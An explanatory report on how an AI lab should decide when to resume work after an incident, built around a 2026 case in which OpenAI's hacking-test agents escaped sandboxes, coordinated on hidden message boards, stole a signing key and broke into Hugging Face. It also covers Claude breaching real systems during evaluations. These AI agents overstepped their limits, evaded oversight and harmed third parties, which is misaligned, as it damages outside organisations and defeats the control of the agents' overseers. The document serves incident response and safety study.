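# Deciding when to resume AI training or deployment after an incident of uncertain scope

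## What a lab has to decide after it stops work

An AI lab sometimes halts part of its work after an incident, in which outsiders have broken into its systems or its own models have done something nobody authorised. The lab must then decide when to resume training, testing and serving its models, and in what order. It often has to decide before investigators know the incident's scope, which is everything the incident affected, including machines, accounts, credentials, data, code, the models themselves and sometimes other companies.

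The problem became practical in 2026. In July, models that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was testing for hacking skill escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had restarted such tests days before, following an earlier compromise. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, then disclosed that its models had also breached real systems during an evaluation, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Waiting until everything is certain takes money and time. OpenAI wrote that meeting the stricter security standards it adopted afterwards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

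### How a frontier lab works

A frontier lab trains the most capable AI models. Training adjusts a model's weights, a very large set of numbers. In pretraining, the lab adjusts the weights until the model becomes good at predicting text from an enormous collection of documents. Reinforcement learning (RL) usually comes later. During a period of RL, called an RL run, the model attempts tasks, a grader scores each attempt, and the training software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. At intervals, the lab saves a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint, which it can test, build on or go back to.

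Much of this training now involves agents, which are models that run commands, open web pages and write files over many steps. Each agent needs a computer to work on. In its technical report on the Hugging Face incident (2026), OpenAI describes giving each run a sandbox, which is an isolated environment with a command line, a browser and a way to install software. The sandbox sits behind a network boundary that the lab controls separately. Training and evaluation used the same sandbox system, so a model could be trained with RL in an environment much like the one in which the lab later tested it.

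In evaluations, a lab may switch off the filters that normally block dangerous work to find out the most a model can do, as OpenAI did in its hacking evaluations. Staff also use models internally, including research models not intended for release. Public deployment adds the most protection: filters on dangerous requests, standing instructions to the model and, in OpenAI's coding product, an optional second model that reviews risky actions before they go ahead.

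Sandboxes still depend on shared infrastructure. OpenAI's agents needed software packages, and the lab preferred not to let them download packages directly from the internet, so it hosted an internal package service called Artifactory for them to use. OpenAI explains in a separate account of the incident that it meant to keep its agents isolated from one another in most settings. A workload is one job that a lab can stop and restart separately, such as a training run, an evaluation or a service for customers. Many research workloads used the same credential to access Artifactory, so jobs that OpenAI meant to keep apart were connected to the same service.

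### Detect, contain, eradicate, recover

There is an established routine for handling ordinary break-ins, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a widely applicable version of it. The older edition, *Computer Security Incident Handling Guide* (2012), has four phases: preparation; detection and analysis; containment, eradication and recovery; and post-incident activity. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025) replaced it, on the grounds that most incidents in 2012 were narrow and over within a day or two, whereas recovery now often takes weeks or months.

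The new edition sorts the work into six functions. Govern, Identify and Protect cover ongoing preparation, while Detect, Respond and Recover deal with the incident itself. Lessons feed back into all six as they arise, instead of at the end as in the old cycle. Containment and eradication now fall under Respond, and recovery has its own function. The change matters less for a restart than it appears to, because all the old stages remain within the new functions and Nelson and colleagues tell organisations to use whichever model suits them.

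Containment, in their definition, means preventing an incident from expanding. It limits what an intruder or model can reach but does not necessarily remove it. Eradication targets what they call "persistence mechanisms and entry points". Persistence is anything left behind that lets the unwanted access or behaviour return after a clean-up. A foothold is one concrete piece of persistence in the computers, such as an added account, a stolen key or an implanted program. Eradication is complete when every foothold is gone and every entry point is closed.

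The guidance is less detailed on the restart itself. Recovery may begin while the response is still going on. Organisations should apply their recovery criteria to the "known and assumed characteristics of the incident", so they will be acting on incomplete knowledge. Before a restored system goes back into use, staff should check it for signs of compromise and fix the root causes. Nelson and colleagues also warn that a superficial search can underestimate an incident and let it continue unnoticed elsewhere. Because the guidance is meant for organisations of every size and sector, it reasonably leaves a lab to decide for itself what the criteria should be and how sure the people checking need to be.

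### Stopped is not the same as safe

A lab that announces a pause tells the public only that some workload has stopped, and even that can be wrong. OpenAI reports that by 23 July 2026 it had shut down all workloads using the family of research models behind the attack, but that on 29 July it found and shut down one more checkpoint from the same family.

Work can also stop without the incident being contained. OpenAI's agents had copied stolen credentials to public sites, and ending the run would not have removed those credentials. NIST's older guide describes a worse case from conventional security, in which a malicious program contacts another machine at regular intervals and wipes or encrypts the disk when a responder unplugs the network cable and the contact fails.

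An incident can be contained while the intruder is still in the system. Defenders sometimes do this on purpose, by steering the intruder into a sandbox where they can watch and collect evidence. Nelson and colleagues warn that the intruder may get further than the defenders planned.

The last gap is between eradicating a compromise and being safe to resume. A lab can close the entry route it found and remove every foothold it knows of, then restart the same workload against a system that has another flaw. This happened to OpenAI, which rebuilt the compromised package service on 6 July with the known routes blocked and resumed its hacking evaluations on 7 July. On 8 July, agents used a previously unknown flaw to reach the internet through the rebuilt service.

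A workload may also be safe to run before eradication is finished elsewhere, provided it shares nothing important with the systems still being cleaned. OpenAI said the incident did not affect its customers' data or the availability of its products.

### Three kinds of incident

What the lab is trying to remove depends on the kind of incident. In the familiar kind, an outside intruder gets in through a software flaw or a stolen password and leaves footholds in the infrastructure. The intruder may also have copied or altered the lab's models. Standard incident response fits this case best.

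In the second kind, a lab's own model acts without authorisation. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, sent investigators to OpenAI after the July attack. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 of them joined the attack. From Hugging Face's side, this was an outside intruder. NIST's definition of an incident covers unauthorised action by a lab's own model, because it includes violations of security policy and does not require a human culprit.

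Guidance written specifically for AI was less useful. CoSAI, an industry coalition on AI security, published its *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* in 2025, about nine months before the attack on Hugging Face. The framework lists "Rogue Agentic AI" among its incident types, but its example is a system that closes a curtain when the user says thanks.

The third kind begins with corrupted training and may come to light only when the model misbehaves. An attacker can slip poisoned examples into the training data or implant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular phrase sets off. Training can also go wrong without an attacker. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) lists badly specified rewards among the possible causes, and describes an April 2025 update that made OpenAI's GPT-4o model excessively flattering. OpenAI said that several changes, each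 of which had looked beneficial alone, may have combined badly. The episode was mild, but OpenAI could offer only a tentative cause even with full access to its own training process.

These kinds can overlap. An intruder who alters training data turns the first into the third. The second and third also overlap. OpenAI found that RL had in some cases rewarded its research model for getting around the limits of its environment, which corrupts training by accident. After the July attack, METR called for investigations into whether misbehaviour traces back to particular RL runs and whether a developer's planned fixes address the root cause. The Decoder reports that work of that scope could take weeks or months. A lab will not want to leave everything switched off for that long.

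Whether anyone was harmed is a poor guide to these decisions. As Ezell and colleagues explain, the OECD, an intergovernmental body, reserves the term "AI incident" for events that lead to harm and calls an event that plausibly could do so a hazard. A lab cannot use that distinction to decide whether to restart, because a foothold that has done no damage yet is just as good a reason to wait.

### Restarting a system and restarting an actor

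When an ordinary company recovers from a break-in, it restores software such as its payroll program and email. That software may have carried the intruder's code, but it did not plan the break-in. The recovery measures that Nelson and colleagues list are therefore all based on the assumption that the problem is in the computers. These measures are restoring from clean backups, rebuilding, patching, changing passwords and, against a very sophisticated intruder whose methods remain partly unknown, replacing the hardware.

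A lab's restart differs from an ordinary company's in two ways. The model it restarts may have caused the incident, and whatever the model learned may survive a complete rebuild of the computers, because its weights are copied unchanged onto the new machines. The nearest parallel at an ordinary company is a dishonest employee, since rebuilding the servers does little good if that employee then gets a login to the new ones.

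The usual security tools can miss a problem that arose in training. File-integrity software, for example, computes a short fingerprint of a file and compares it with an earlier one. A match is very strong evidence that nobody has changed the file in between. Run on a checkpoint, this check would detect an outsider's tampering with the weights after the lab saved them. But if an RL run taught the model to break out of sandboxes, the fingerprint would still match, because the weights already encoded that behaviour when the lab saved them.

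Some evidence supports this worry. OpenAI reports that the agents which found a new way to pass messages through the rebuilt package service ran on a model whose training had overlapped with the period when the earlier message board and internet access existed. The evidence is only suggestive. OpenAI says such training "likely" made the idea more evident to the model, but METR describes how agents could have worked it out afresh when they were stuck on impossible tasks and noticed traces of one another in the service's stored files. Which explanation is right may not matter much for the restart decision, because the behaviour returned about a day after the tests resumed.

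The obvious remedy is to return to a known-good state, a copy the lab has reason to believe predates the incident or was unaffected by it. CoSAI recommends rolling models back to a trusted version and validating checkpoints against performance and fairness thresholds before deployment. Those thresholds are poorly suited to this purpose, because a model that breaks out of its sandbox can perform very well, and in some of OpenAI's training tasks breaking the rules was what earned the reward. It is also not obvious how far to roll back. In one of the RL runs behind the research model, out-of-bounds probing of infrastructure increased during training, so there is no clear date before which every checkpoint is fine.

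A lab can also abandon the model instead of trying to fix it. On 25 July OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model and the models it had derived from it. Abandoning a model is simpler than fixing it, but the lab has to know which other models share the same training.

### One decision for each workload

A lab has to decide separately which workloads can resume. Immediately after the July incident, OpenAI paused frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools with internet access. It then restored a more limited way of running code and, by its own account, decided workload by workload what could resume. By mid-August, Axios reported, the company had paused RL training of models meant for deployment for two weeks and was still holding back its largest planned RL run. A significant number of cyber-related workloads, and of those involving its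 forthcoming Astra model, also remained paused.

A lab has good reason to decide separately for each setting, because the same weights can be far more dangerous in one than in another. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI put models through the same hacking test with the instructions and software it uses in its coding product, and their tendency to attack infrastructure outside the task could drop to less than one percent of the earlier level. This supports treating a service for customers differently from a hacking test with the filters off, though a lower rate in one experiment doesn't guarantee a low rate in every use customers find for a model.

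Another reason to treat training separately is that an RL run changes the weights, while an evaluation does not. Resuming a run from a bad checkpoint can therefore strengthen the behaviour that caused the stop. The quality of the evidence also varies between workloads. OpenAI told reporters that before the incident it had closely monitored only its "highest risk workloads", according to Fortune (2026), so the lack of an alarm in other workloads was weak evidence that nothing had happened there.

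A lab can decide about each workload separately only if the workloads are separate, and the shared package service can connect them. If a harmless-looking training job and a hacking evaluation both write to the same store, restarting the first can reopen a channel for the second. OpenAI eventually removed Artifactory from its research sandboxes. A lab that cannot do the same has to find out, before it restarts a job, what that job still shares with the ones it has left off.

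## A restart that failed: OpenAI, June to July 2026

OpenAI's July restart went wrong in Artifactory, the package service that connected its supposedly separate workloads. OpenAI had rebuilt Artifactory before resuming its hacking evaluations, but four days after the restart, agents were inside Hugging Face's systems.

Nearly all of the detail comes from OpenAI's technical report, the company's account of its own mistakes, which ends with a table of events timed to the minute in UTC. METR did not see the report before publication and did not try to confirm it, though METR's investigators had about 1,300 agent transcripts, mostly from 7 to 13 July. Most of the transcripts were extremely long, so the investigators used AI agents for much of the analysis and inspected only a small number of passages themselves. They describe the AI agents' analysis as often unreliable.

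### The first compromise, 26 June to 4 July

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks that each require a model to turn a particular software flaw into a working attack. On the evening of 26 June, some of them found a flaw in an old part of Artifactory's login system. The flaw let agents exchange a low-privilege credential that many jobs shared for an administrator's. Within about twenty minutes, they had created two administrator accounts. By 23:01 they were downloading a plugin, a script that adds functions to the service. This one let them run commands on it. These footholds would keep working after somebody fixed the flaw.

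The next day a monitoring tool flagged a scan for open network ports inside the research environment. Responders traced the scan to an ExploitGym evaluation. They also saw that agents were using Artifactory as an improvised message board and to reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to be stopped.

OpenAI does not explain that advice. The reason may be that a test of hacking skill is bound to set off alarms designed to detect hacking. But the tasks called for attacks on assigned targets, which did not include the package service.

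Stopping the run might have helped a good deal, because the first confirmed use of a plugin to run commands came on 29 June, two days after the alert. But stopping the run would not have been enough by itself, since the new accounts would have outlasted it and agents were sharing credentials on the message board. The run continued, and the agents' activity grew so heavy that Artifactory went down late on 4 July.

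### The clean-up, 5 and 6 July

The outage drew attention to the problem, which the alert had failed to do. While restoring the service on 5 July, responders found an unauthorised account, unauthorised package stores, altered settings and plugins that could run commands. They concluded that somebody had administrator-level control. They took the service offline, preserved its storage as evidence and revoked the agents' credentials.

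A rebuilt Artifactory came online at 01:16 on 6 July, less than five and a half hours after the time OpenAI gives for the discovery. New research jobs no longer received the shared credential. OpenAI blocked the vulnerable login paths, limited the kinds of request agents could send, and reported the flaw to JFrog, which makes Artifactory. OpenAI also deleted the agents' messages, according to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), a chronology drawn from an OpenAI talk at the Black Hat security conference. The deletion may have been a by-product of the rebuild, since the leaders of the response had not realized there was a message board.

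This was decent work by the usual standards of incident response. Rebuilding a service is safer than deleting suspicious accounts one at a time, because it can remove footholds nobody has noticed. In OpenAI's narrative, responders found one unauthorised account, but its table lists two, so they may have missed one. No later event in the table traces back to either account or to the plugins.

There was some evidence that the repair had worked. At 12:56 on 6 July, three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt service failed. OpenAI does not say who made them. They may have been tests of the block by staff. It would be much more worrying if agents made them, because agents in some other job would still have been trying to get out half a day after the rebuild, before the hacking evaluations had resumed.

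### Out again, 8 to 13 July

The evaluations resumed on 7 July. At 00:06 on 8 July, less than 47 hours after the rebuilt service came up, agents loaded a public bug-tracking page. They had found a separate flaw in Artifactory that OpenAI had not known about.

By 16:01 that day the agents also had a new message board. They put messages in the names of folders, rather than writing notes into files as they had on the old board. This required only the permissions an agent needed to install packages. METR found that more than 50 agents were using the main board within a few hours of its first message.

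OpenAI restarted with little caution. According to METR, it launched tens of thousands of agents in the new experiments and added further batches on 10 and 11 July, when earlier ones had already been on the internet for days. On 10 July an agent found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset and posted them to the board. On 11 July agents ran their first commands on Hugging Face's production servers. According to OpenAI's later reconstruction, by 13 July they had run code on 41 of those servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

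OpenAI did not know about the attack, so it did nothing to end it. A large share of the agents' runs stopped at about the same time early on 12 July, for reasons METR could not determine, and Hugging Face cut off the remaining access on 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer, to find out whether the attackers had affected its data.

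### The leftover key, 19 July

On 13 July, while some agents were still inside Hugging Face, others broke into the rebuilt Artifactory through another previously unknown flaw and stole its signing key. Artifactory signs the credentials it issues with this key and accepts any credential with a valid signature, so anyone who holds the key can forge an administrator's credential at any time. The service's owner has to replace the key to prevent this, because deleting accounts or revoking passwords does not stop new forgeries.

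Agents left key material in a part of Artifactory's storage that anyone on the system could read without logging in, along with the means to decrypt it and code for forging credentials. Six days later, agents in a separate ExploitGym run found these files and made themselves administrators. The key appears to be the one stolen on 13 July, since no earlier theft in OpenAI's table fits, but OpenAI does not say so outright. It notes that the agents did not need to keep an implanted program running because they could issue themselves new credentials.

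They ran on a different model from the one that had led the attack on Hugging Face. It belonged to the same family as OpenAI's forthcoming Astra model and had gone through different post-training, the later stage of training that shapes much of a model's behaviour.

A monitoring tool raised an alert at 12:03 on 19 July about unusual use of Artifactory's internal roles. Responders began stopping the runs at 17:37. Between those times, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's monitoring tool. The larger clean-up started that night and continued into the following days.

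### Three ways for a restart to fail

A restart can fail because a foothold remains, a route in or out is still open, or the actor that caused the incident has not changed. All three contributed in July, at different times.

**A foothold left behind** explains how agents regained administrator access on 19 July, but not how they got out on 8 July. The agents who got out that day used no leftover account, plugin or password that OpenAI has identified, and the key that mattered later was still safe. So the clean-up of 5 and 6 July probably removed the footholds that existed then. The foothold used on 19 July dates from after the restart, and nobody looked for it because nobody knew there had been a second incident.

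OpenAI's table lists agents exchanging messages on a second instance of Artifactory from 17 June, and its report does not say whether the July clean-up covered that instance. Old messages there could have served as instructions for later agents. But OpenAI reports no case of this, and the agents that came back in July invented a new way of writing messages, which suggests they were not simply continuing from the old board.

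The events of 19 July also show that one party can use a foothold that another left. If OpenAI had withdrawn the research model that led the attack on 14 July, the key material would still have been in a readable folder, where a model with different training could find it. Similarly, arresting an intruder who has published a company's passwords doesn't make the passwords safe again.

Agents got out on 8 July through a route OpenAI had not closed. OpenAI had blocked the flaw that gave agents administrator rights, but they did not need those rights to reach the internet. Artifactory fetches packages from elsewhere, so an agent only had to get it to fetch something else. Agents had first managed this on 26 May, a month before any of them became an administrator. The limits on requests that OpenAI added in July addressed the right problem and may have stopped the three attempts on 6 July. But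 agents in sandboxes could still reach a machine with access to the outside world, so they needed only one more flaw to get out.

The repair to the login system was similarly incomplete. On 9 July, Artifactory issued access tokens valid for a year to agents that had not logged in, through a path OpenAI had not blocked. The agents then tried to turn ordinary access into administrator rights, but failed until they stole the signing key on 13 July.

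An open route also contributed to the incident of 19 July. In another run that day, agents noticed that their host machine's operating system had a recent, publicly known flaw. They downloaded a published attack, adapted it and used it to break out of their container. A patch or some other protection may well have been possible because this flaw was public, unlike the flaw of 8 July, which nobody could have patched in advance because nobody had reported it.

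**The models had not changed**, which explains why agents used the openings they found. The clean-up dealt with the service, and OpenAI reports no change to the models before 7 July. OpenAI gave them the same test, with the usual filters on dangerous work still off. The test was part of the problem, because an agent with a very large budget and a task it cannot do has time to look for something else to try. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been answered correctly by any model in OpenAI's runs, and OpenAI found that 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the message board came from this group.

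It is less clear how much the models had learned from earlier incidents. According to Willison, OpenAI began training its "highly persistent" research model on 11 June, with access to Artifactory and to the notes other agents had left there. METR estimates that about 95 percent of the agents in the attack ran on this model. The other 5 percent or so ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of a model OpenAI had already released. METR doesn't say how many agents of each kind OpenAI launched, so the split doesn't show that the research model was that much more inclined to attack. But the presence of GPT-5.6 Sol agents suggests that holding back only the research model might not have prevented the attack.

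The break-in at Hugging Face required both a flaw in Artifactory that gave a way out of the sandbox and a model that would stray from its task to exploit it. On 7 July OpenAI had done nothing about the model, so the restart depended on Artifactory having no further flaw that agents could find.

### What the responders knew on 7 July

Some of this was unknown to everyone at the time, and some was known inside OpenAI but not to the people leading the response. The table compares the information those leaders had, as far as OpenAI has described it, with what came out later.

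| | Response leaders on 7 July | Findings published later |
|---|---|---|
| When it began | An outage on 4 July, with signs of an administrator-level compromise | Agents wrote their first known stray file to Artifactory on 20 April and reached the internet through it on 26 May |
| Contact between agents | The message board and its importance were not apparent to them | Agents had been leaving one another messages since mid-May |
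| Weaknesses in Artifactory | The login flaw, now blocked | Agents used at least three more previously unknown flaws between 8 and 13 July |
| The models | Agents had done it | The main model had trained since 11 June with access to other agents' notes |

The second row is the most awkward for OpenAI. Around 26 May, an internal team had watched an agent use the message board and seen agents reach the internet without permission. The 27 June responders also described the board, only eight days before the July investigation opened. Yet the leaders who handled the July clean-up were unaware of the board or did not see why it mattered.

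If they had understood it, they would have assessed the incident differently. When agents working alone gain administrator access, the problem is mainly with Artifactory. When agents share credentials and techniques, whatever one of them finds can reach all the others, so a new run of thousands of agents is much more dangerous than a new run of ten. A rebuild can delete the messages, but agents can write new ones if they can all still write to the same place.

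### Was the restart reasonable at the time?

The people who decided to resume have a fair defense. They had found a break-in and a plausible entry point. They rebuilt the service instead of patching around the damage, revoked the credentials and told the vendor. The only harm they knew of was an outage in a research system. The flaw that undid their work was new to them, and any missed warning looks plainer in hindsight than it did at the time. OpenAI's spokesperson made a related point about the incident as a whole, telling the Associated Press that California's lawsuit over it singles the company out for a challenge every major lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

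Critics reject this. Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, reported that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. The Attorney General of California's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November, calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because, it alleges, OpenAI was using a flawed environment to test models it knew to be dangerous. These are allegations, and they concern more than the restart. Even if the attack was foreseeable in general, the decision to restart could still have been sensible.

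The defence looks reasonable if only the response leaders' knowledge counts, because they did not know about the message board. But two groups of staff had already seen it, so the defence is weak if the whole company's knowledge counts. That seems the better standard for a decision to restart, because part of the leaders' job was to find out what colleagues had already noticed, and the alert of 27 June concerned the same service and the same benchmark. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

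Even by the narrower standard, the decision was not fully justified. The leaders had revoked the agents' credentials and limited what agents could request, so they evidently knew that agents were responsible. They also knew that those agents had found a flaw in Artifactory that its maker had apparently not known about. OpenAI was about to give models of the same kind a large budget and ask them to break software, and those models would be able to reach the same service. It was reasonable to expect another flaw, even though nobody could have identified it in advance. Agents then used at least three more in six days, which cannot be held against the people who decided on 7 July but does suggest that expecting another would have been realistic.

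A long delay would have held up useful work, because OpenAI relies on these evaluations to decide what safeguards a model needs before release. But the research model was an internal prototype that few staff used and that OpenAI did not intend to release. OpenAI could also have restarted on a smaller scale, running a few dozen agents with their software already installed and no package service, and having people review what they did. With a smaller run, each agent would also have had fewer other agents to find.

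So the defence justifies putting Artifactory back into service for ordinary jobs, but not resuming the hacking evaluations a day later at full scale with the same models and tasks. This conclusion is somewhat tentative because nobody outside OpenAI knows whether there was a discussion on 7 July, or what it was like. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complains that the company's report contains essentially none of its employees' reasoning, and METR's agreement with OpenAI left the company's handling of the incident out of scope. If anyone proposed a smaller restart and dropped the idea for a good reason, OpenAI has not published that reason.

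Better monitoring might have limited the damage even after a bad decision. OpenAI says that the system it now uses to read its models' reasoning would have paged its security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face, though it made this estimate after it knew what to look for. In July its monitoring of models' reasoning focused on staff use of coding agents and much less on research workloads like these. Twelve days passed between the restart and the alert of 19 July, and for most of that time OpenAI would have seen the lack of an alarm as a sign that the repair had worked.

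## How investigators establish what an incident touched

A lab that wants better evidence than an absence of alerts has to search for the rest of the incident. Security investigators call this scoping. They start wherever the incident was first detected, often a single machine or account, and work outwards until they can list everything the intruder or model reached. In July, OpenAI rebuilt Artifactory in only a few hours, which was evidently too little time to establish that agents had been reaching the internet through it since May.

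### Preserving evidence and dating events

Investigators begin by copying whatever the clean-up will destroy, such as disks, memory and logs. Rebuilding a system removes both an intruder's footholds and the evidence of when the intruder created them.

An AI agent leaves some records that a human intruder does not. Ezell and colleagues want developers to keep logs of what an agent did, documentation of the system it ran on and information about its tools. The logs should include the agent's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. In one case they cite, an OpenAI agent's chain of thought showed that it planned to cheat on an evaluation.

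Investigators should copy the evidence early and in full. OpenAI copied the agents' main message board on 20 July, a day after agents gained administrator rights on the system that held it. METR thinks it unlikely that agents had altered the board by then, but could not rule it out.

Investigators then arrange events from different machines into a single timeline. This can be laborious. The transcripts that OpenAI gave METR had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. The investigators looked for moments when an agent saw the time, for example by checking the date on its computer, and estimated the times of the actions in between. They checked the method against exact times that OpenAI retrieved for 20 actions.

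A timeline helps investigators rule out explanations, because an attacker can't use a stolen credential before the theft. This is how they can link the forged credentials of 19 July to the signing key stolen on 13 July. The timeline also shows the earliest known sign of the incident, though the incident often began earlier.

### Turning one finding into the next search

Investigators use each finding to search for related traces elsewhere. If they discover an unauthorised account on one server, they search every server for the account's name, the address its creator connected from and the programs it ran. Security staff call such a trace an indicator of compromise.

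OpenAI's agents began their messages with the letters "zz", which gave investigators a convenient indicator. OpenAI searched its ExploitGym transcripts from 7 to 13 July for those letters next to the board's location and found 1,196 matching transcripts. Such a search is fast, but it only finds activity that resembles something investigators already know about. Some agents also passed files to one another through an outside service, and this search would not have detected those transfers.

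Stolen credentials open systems that the intruder may not have touched yet, so investigators have to list what each credential gives access to and search there too.

This can lead far from the original break-in. On 11 May 2026, an attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 software packages from TanStack, an open-source project. The packages stole credentials from the computers of developers who installed them, according to The Hacker News' *CrowdSec Says TanStack npm Attack Led to Copy of 170 Private GitHub* (2026). One victim worked on Nx Console, an extension for a code editor, and attackers then published a malicious version of that extension. An employee of the code-hosting company GitHub installed it, and the attackers copied about 3,800 of GitHub's private code repositories, according to Help Net Security's *GitHub, Grafana Labs breaches traced back to TanStack supply chain compromise*.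 A search of GitHub's computers for malicious TanStack packages could have found nothing, because the attack reached GitHub through the Nx Console extension.

Grafana Labs, which makes software for monitoring computer systems, replaced its exposed credentials on 11 May and believed it had found them all, according to its *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026). But it had missed one, which intruders began using on 14 May to copy all of the company's repositories. Grafana Labs found out two days later, when its security team saw a ransom demand.

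The second time, the company suspended or replaced every credential the intruders might have been able to reach, instead of relying on its list of stolen ones. This took about 30 hours from the moment it confirmed the compromise. The rule is much safer because staff can work out which credentials were reachable from the way the system is built, without depending on an investigation to identify every stolen one. It also disrupts work. Grafana Labs froze all non-critical code changes on 18 May and began lifting the freeze on 26 May, one repository at a time, after reviewing each in full.

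An AI lab could have many more places to search. OpenAI's agents read 956 stored secrets on 19 July, and investigators had another place to search for each secret that still worked.

### When searches stop adding anything

Investigators repeat this process, using the results of each round to plan the next. They usually stop when a full round turns up no new machine, account or credential. This is a sensible place to stop, but the result shows only that their current methods can find nothing more in the records they have.

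On their first two visits to OpenAI, METR's investigators worked with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had assembled by searching for signs of particular steps in the attack. If they had kept searching those transcripts, they would eventually have stopped learning anything new, even though roughly 70 percent of the relevant agent activity was in transcripts they did not have.

The investigators discovered the gap when they drew 100 random messages from the board and tried to trace each one to an agent in their data. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators could trace only three of those. OpenAI later traced six of the fifteen with a more thorough search. It also repeated the test on about 300 messages clearly about the attack and traced a quarter of them. On 15 August, it gave METR the larger set of transcripts. This time the investigators could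 trace 99 of 100 random messages to an agent in their data.

A lab should run a test like this before it relies on any search, because the test can expose missing records that more searching would not. It has limits, though. METR believes its final set covers agents responsible for "well over 95%" of activity on the board, which is a fair best estimate, but one failure in 100 is statistically compatible with nearly 5 percent missing. The test also could not have detected an agent that attacked something alone without posting to the board.

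When its own searches stop turning up new evidence, a lab can hire an outside firm for a compromise assessment, which searches the whole environment for signs of any past or present intrusion without assuming that the known incident is the only one. Outsiders may ask questions that the staff have stopped asking. Grafana Labs brought in the security firm Mandiant and let it query the company's logs directly. Mandiant finished on 18 June and found no evidence that anyone had tampered with the code Grafana Labs delivers to users.

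Mandiant could choose its own queries, so it could find evidence that Grafana Labs had not searched for, but it was much less able to detect events that Grafana Labs' systems had never logged.

### The arithmetic of a clean search

A lab can calculate how much a clean search should reassure it. Suppose investigators think there is a 30 percent chance that something remains hidden. This starting estimate, p, is a judgement based on factors such as how much access the intruder had and for how long. Suppose also that their search has an 80 percent chance of finding hidden persistence if it is there (the detection probability, d), and that it finds nothing.

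Out of 100 incidents like this one, 30 would have something hidden, and the search would find it in 24 of them. The other 6 would look clean, as would the 70 with nothing to find. So 6 of the 76 clean results would be wrong, or about 8 percent. In general, the probability that persistence remains after a clean search is

p(1 − d) / (p(1 − d) + 1 − p)

The formula assumes that investigators can resolve any false alarms, so a clean system always gets a clean result. The table applies the formula to a few cases, all starting from p = 0.30.

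| What investigators did, finding nothing | Probability that persistence remains |
|---|---|
| One search with d = 0.80 | 0.08 |
| The same search again, with the same blind spot | 0.08 |
| A second search with d = 0.50, independent of the first | 0.04 |
| A second search with d = 0.80, independent of the first | 0.02 |
| One search with d = 0.30 | 0.23 |

The second row shows why repeating a search can add little. Suppose the first search misses a fifth of footholds because they are on machines that keep no logs. A second team with the same logs will miss the same fifth, however skilled it is, so its clean result adds nothing. In practice two searches usually overlap only partly, and the answer is between 0.08 and 0.02.

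A fairly weak search of different records can be more useful than carefully repeating a strong search of the same ones. Network traffic is a good second source because it doesn't depend on the logs of the machine under suspicion. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, discovered an incident this way. On 28 July it noticed unusual data transfers leaving its systems, and an investigation then found that agents had acted against real people and organisations during a hacking test, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*.

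The weak point in the calculation is d, which a lab rarely knows and can easily overestimate. A search only works if the system recorded the activity, the record survived unaltered and the investigators recognised it. If each has a 90 percent chance, d is only about 0.73. A lab can partly measure d by planting harmless test footholds and counting how many the searchers find, but this only covers the kinds of foothold somebody thought to plant.

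### Reading a sample of runs

Labs run their models too many times for staff to read every transcript, so staff may read a random sample. If a fraction r of all runs are bad, the chance that n randomly drawn runs are all clean is (1 − r)^n. That chance falls to 5 percent when r is about 3/n, so a lab that finds no bad runs in its sample can say with 95 percent confidence that the true rate is no higher than about 3/n.

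If a lab reads 1,000 of its 100,000 runs and finds nothing wrong, as many as 0.3 percent of the runs, or about 300, could still be bad. This calculation assumes that the readers would recognise every bad run they read. If they would notice only half of them, the bound doubles to about 600.

A random sample is more likely to catch a common problem than a rare one. In the AISI test, agents took unsanctioned action in 10 of 122 runs, so reading about 30 runs at random would have given a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one of the 10. Anthropic found only six bad runs among 141,006 hacking evaluations. A random sample of 1,000 would have had about a 4 percent chance of including any of the six, and a 95 percent chance would have required reading roughly 55,000.

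The rate of a behaviour may also be the wrong thing to measure when deciding whether to restart, because a single run can steal a signing key and leave it where every later run can read it. A sample of runs can show that the behaviour is uncommon, but it is weak evidence that no run left a foothold.

### Searching every run

After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic reviewed every hacking evaluation in which Claude could have obtained internet access. It began the review on 23 July and by the next day had identified three incidents, the earliest from April, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

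In all three incidents, Claude was doing a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model must break into a simulated network and retrieve a hidden piece of data. According to the prompt, Claude had no internet access, but it did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that provided the test environment.

Four of the six bad runs belonged to one incident. The exercise used a fictional company whose name matched a real website, and Claude Opus 4.7 broke into the real company's systems and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that was publicly available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One of those systems belonged to a security company, and Claude used credentials from it to get further into the company's infrastructure. In the third incident,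 an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded the target was real.

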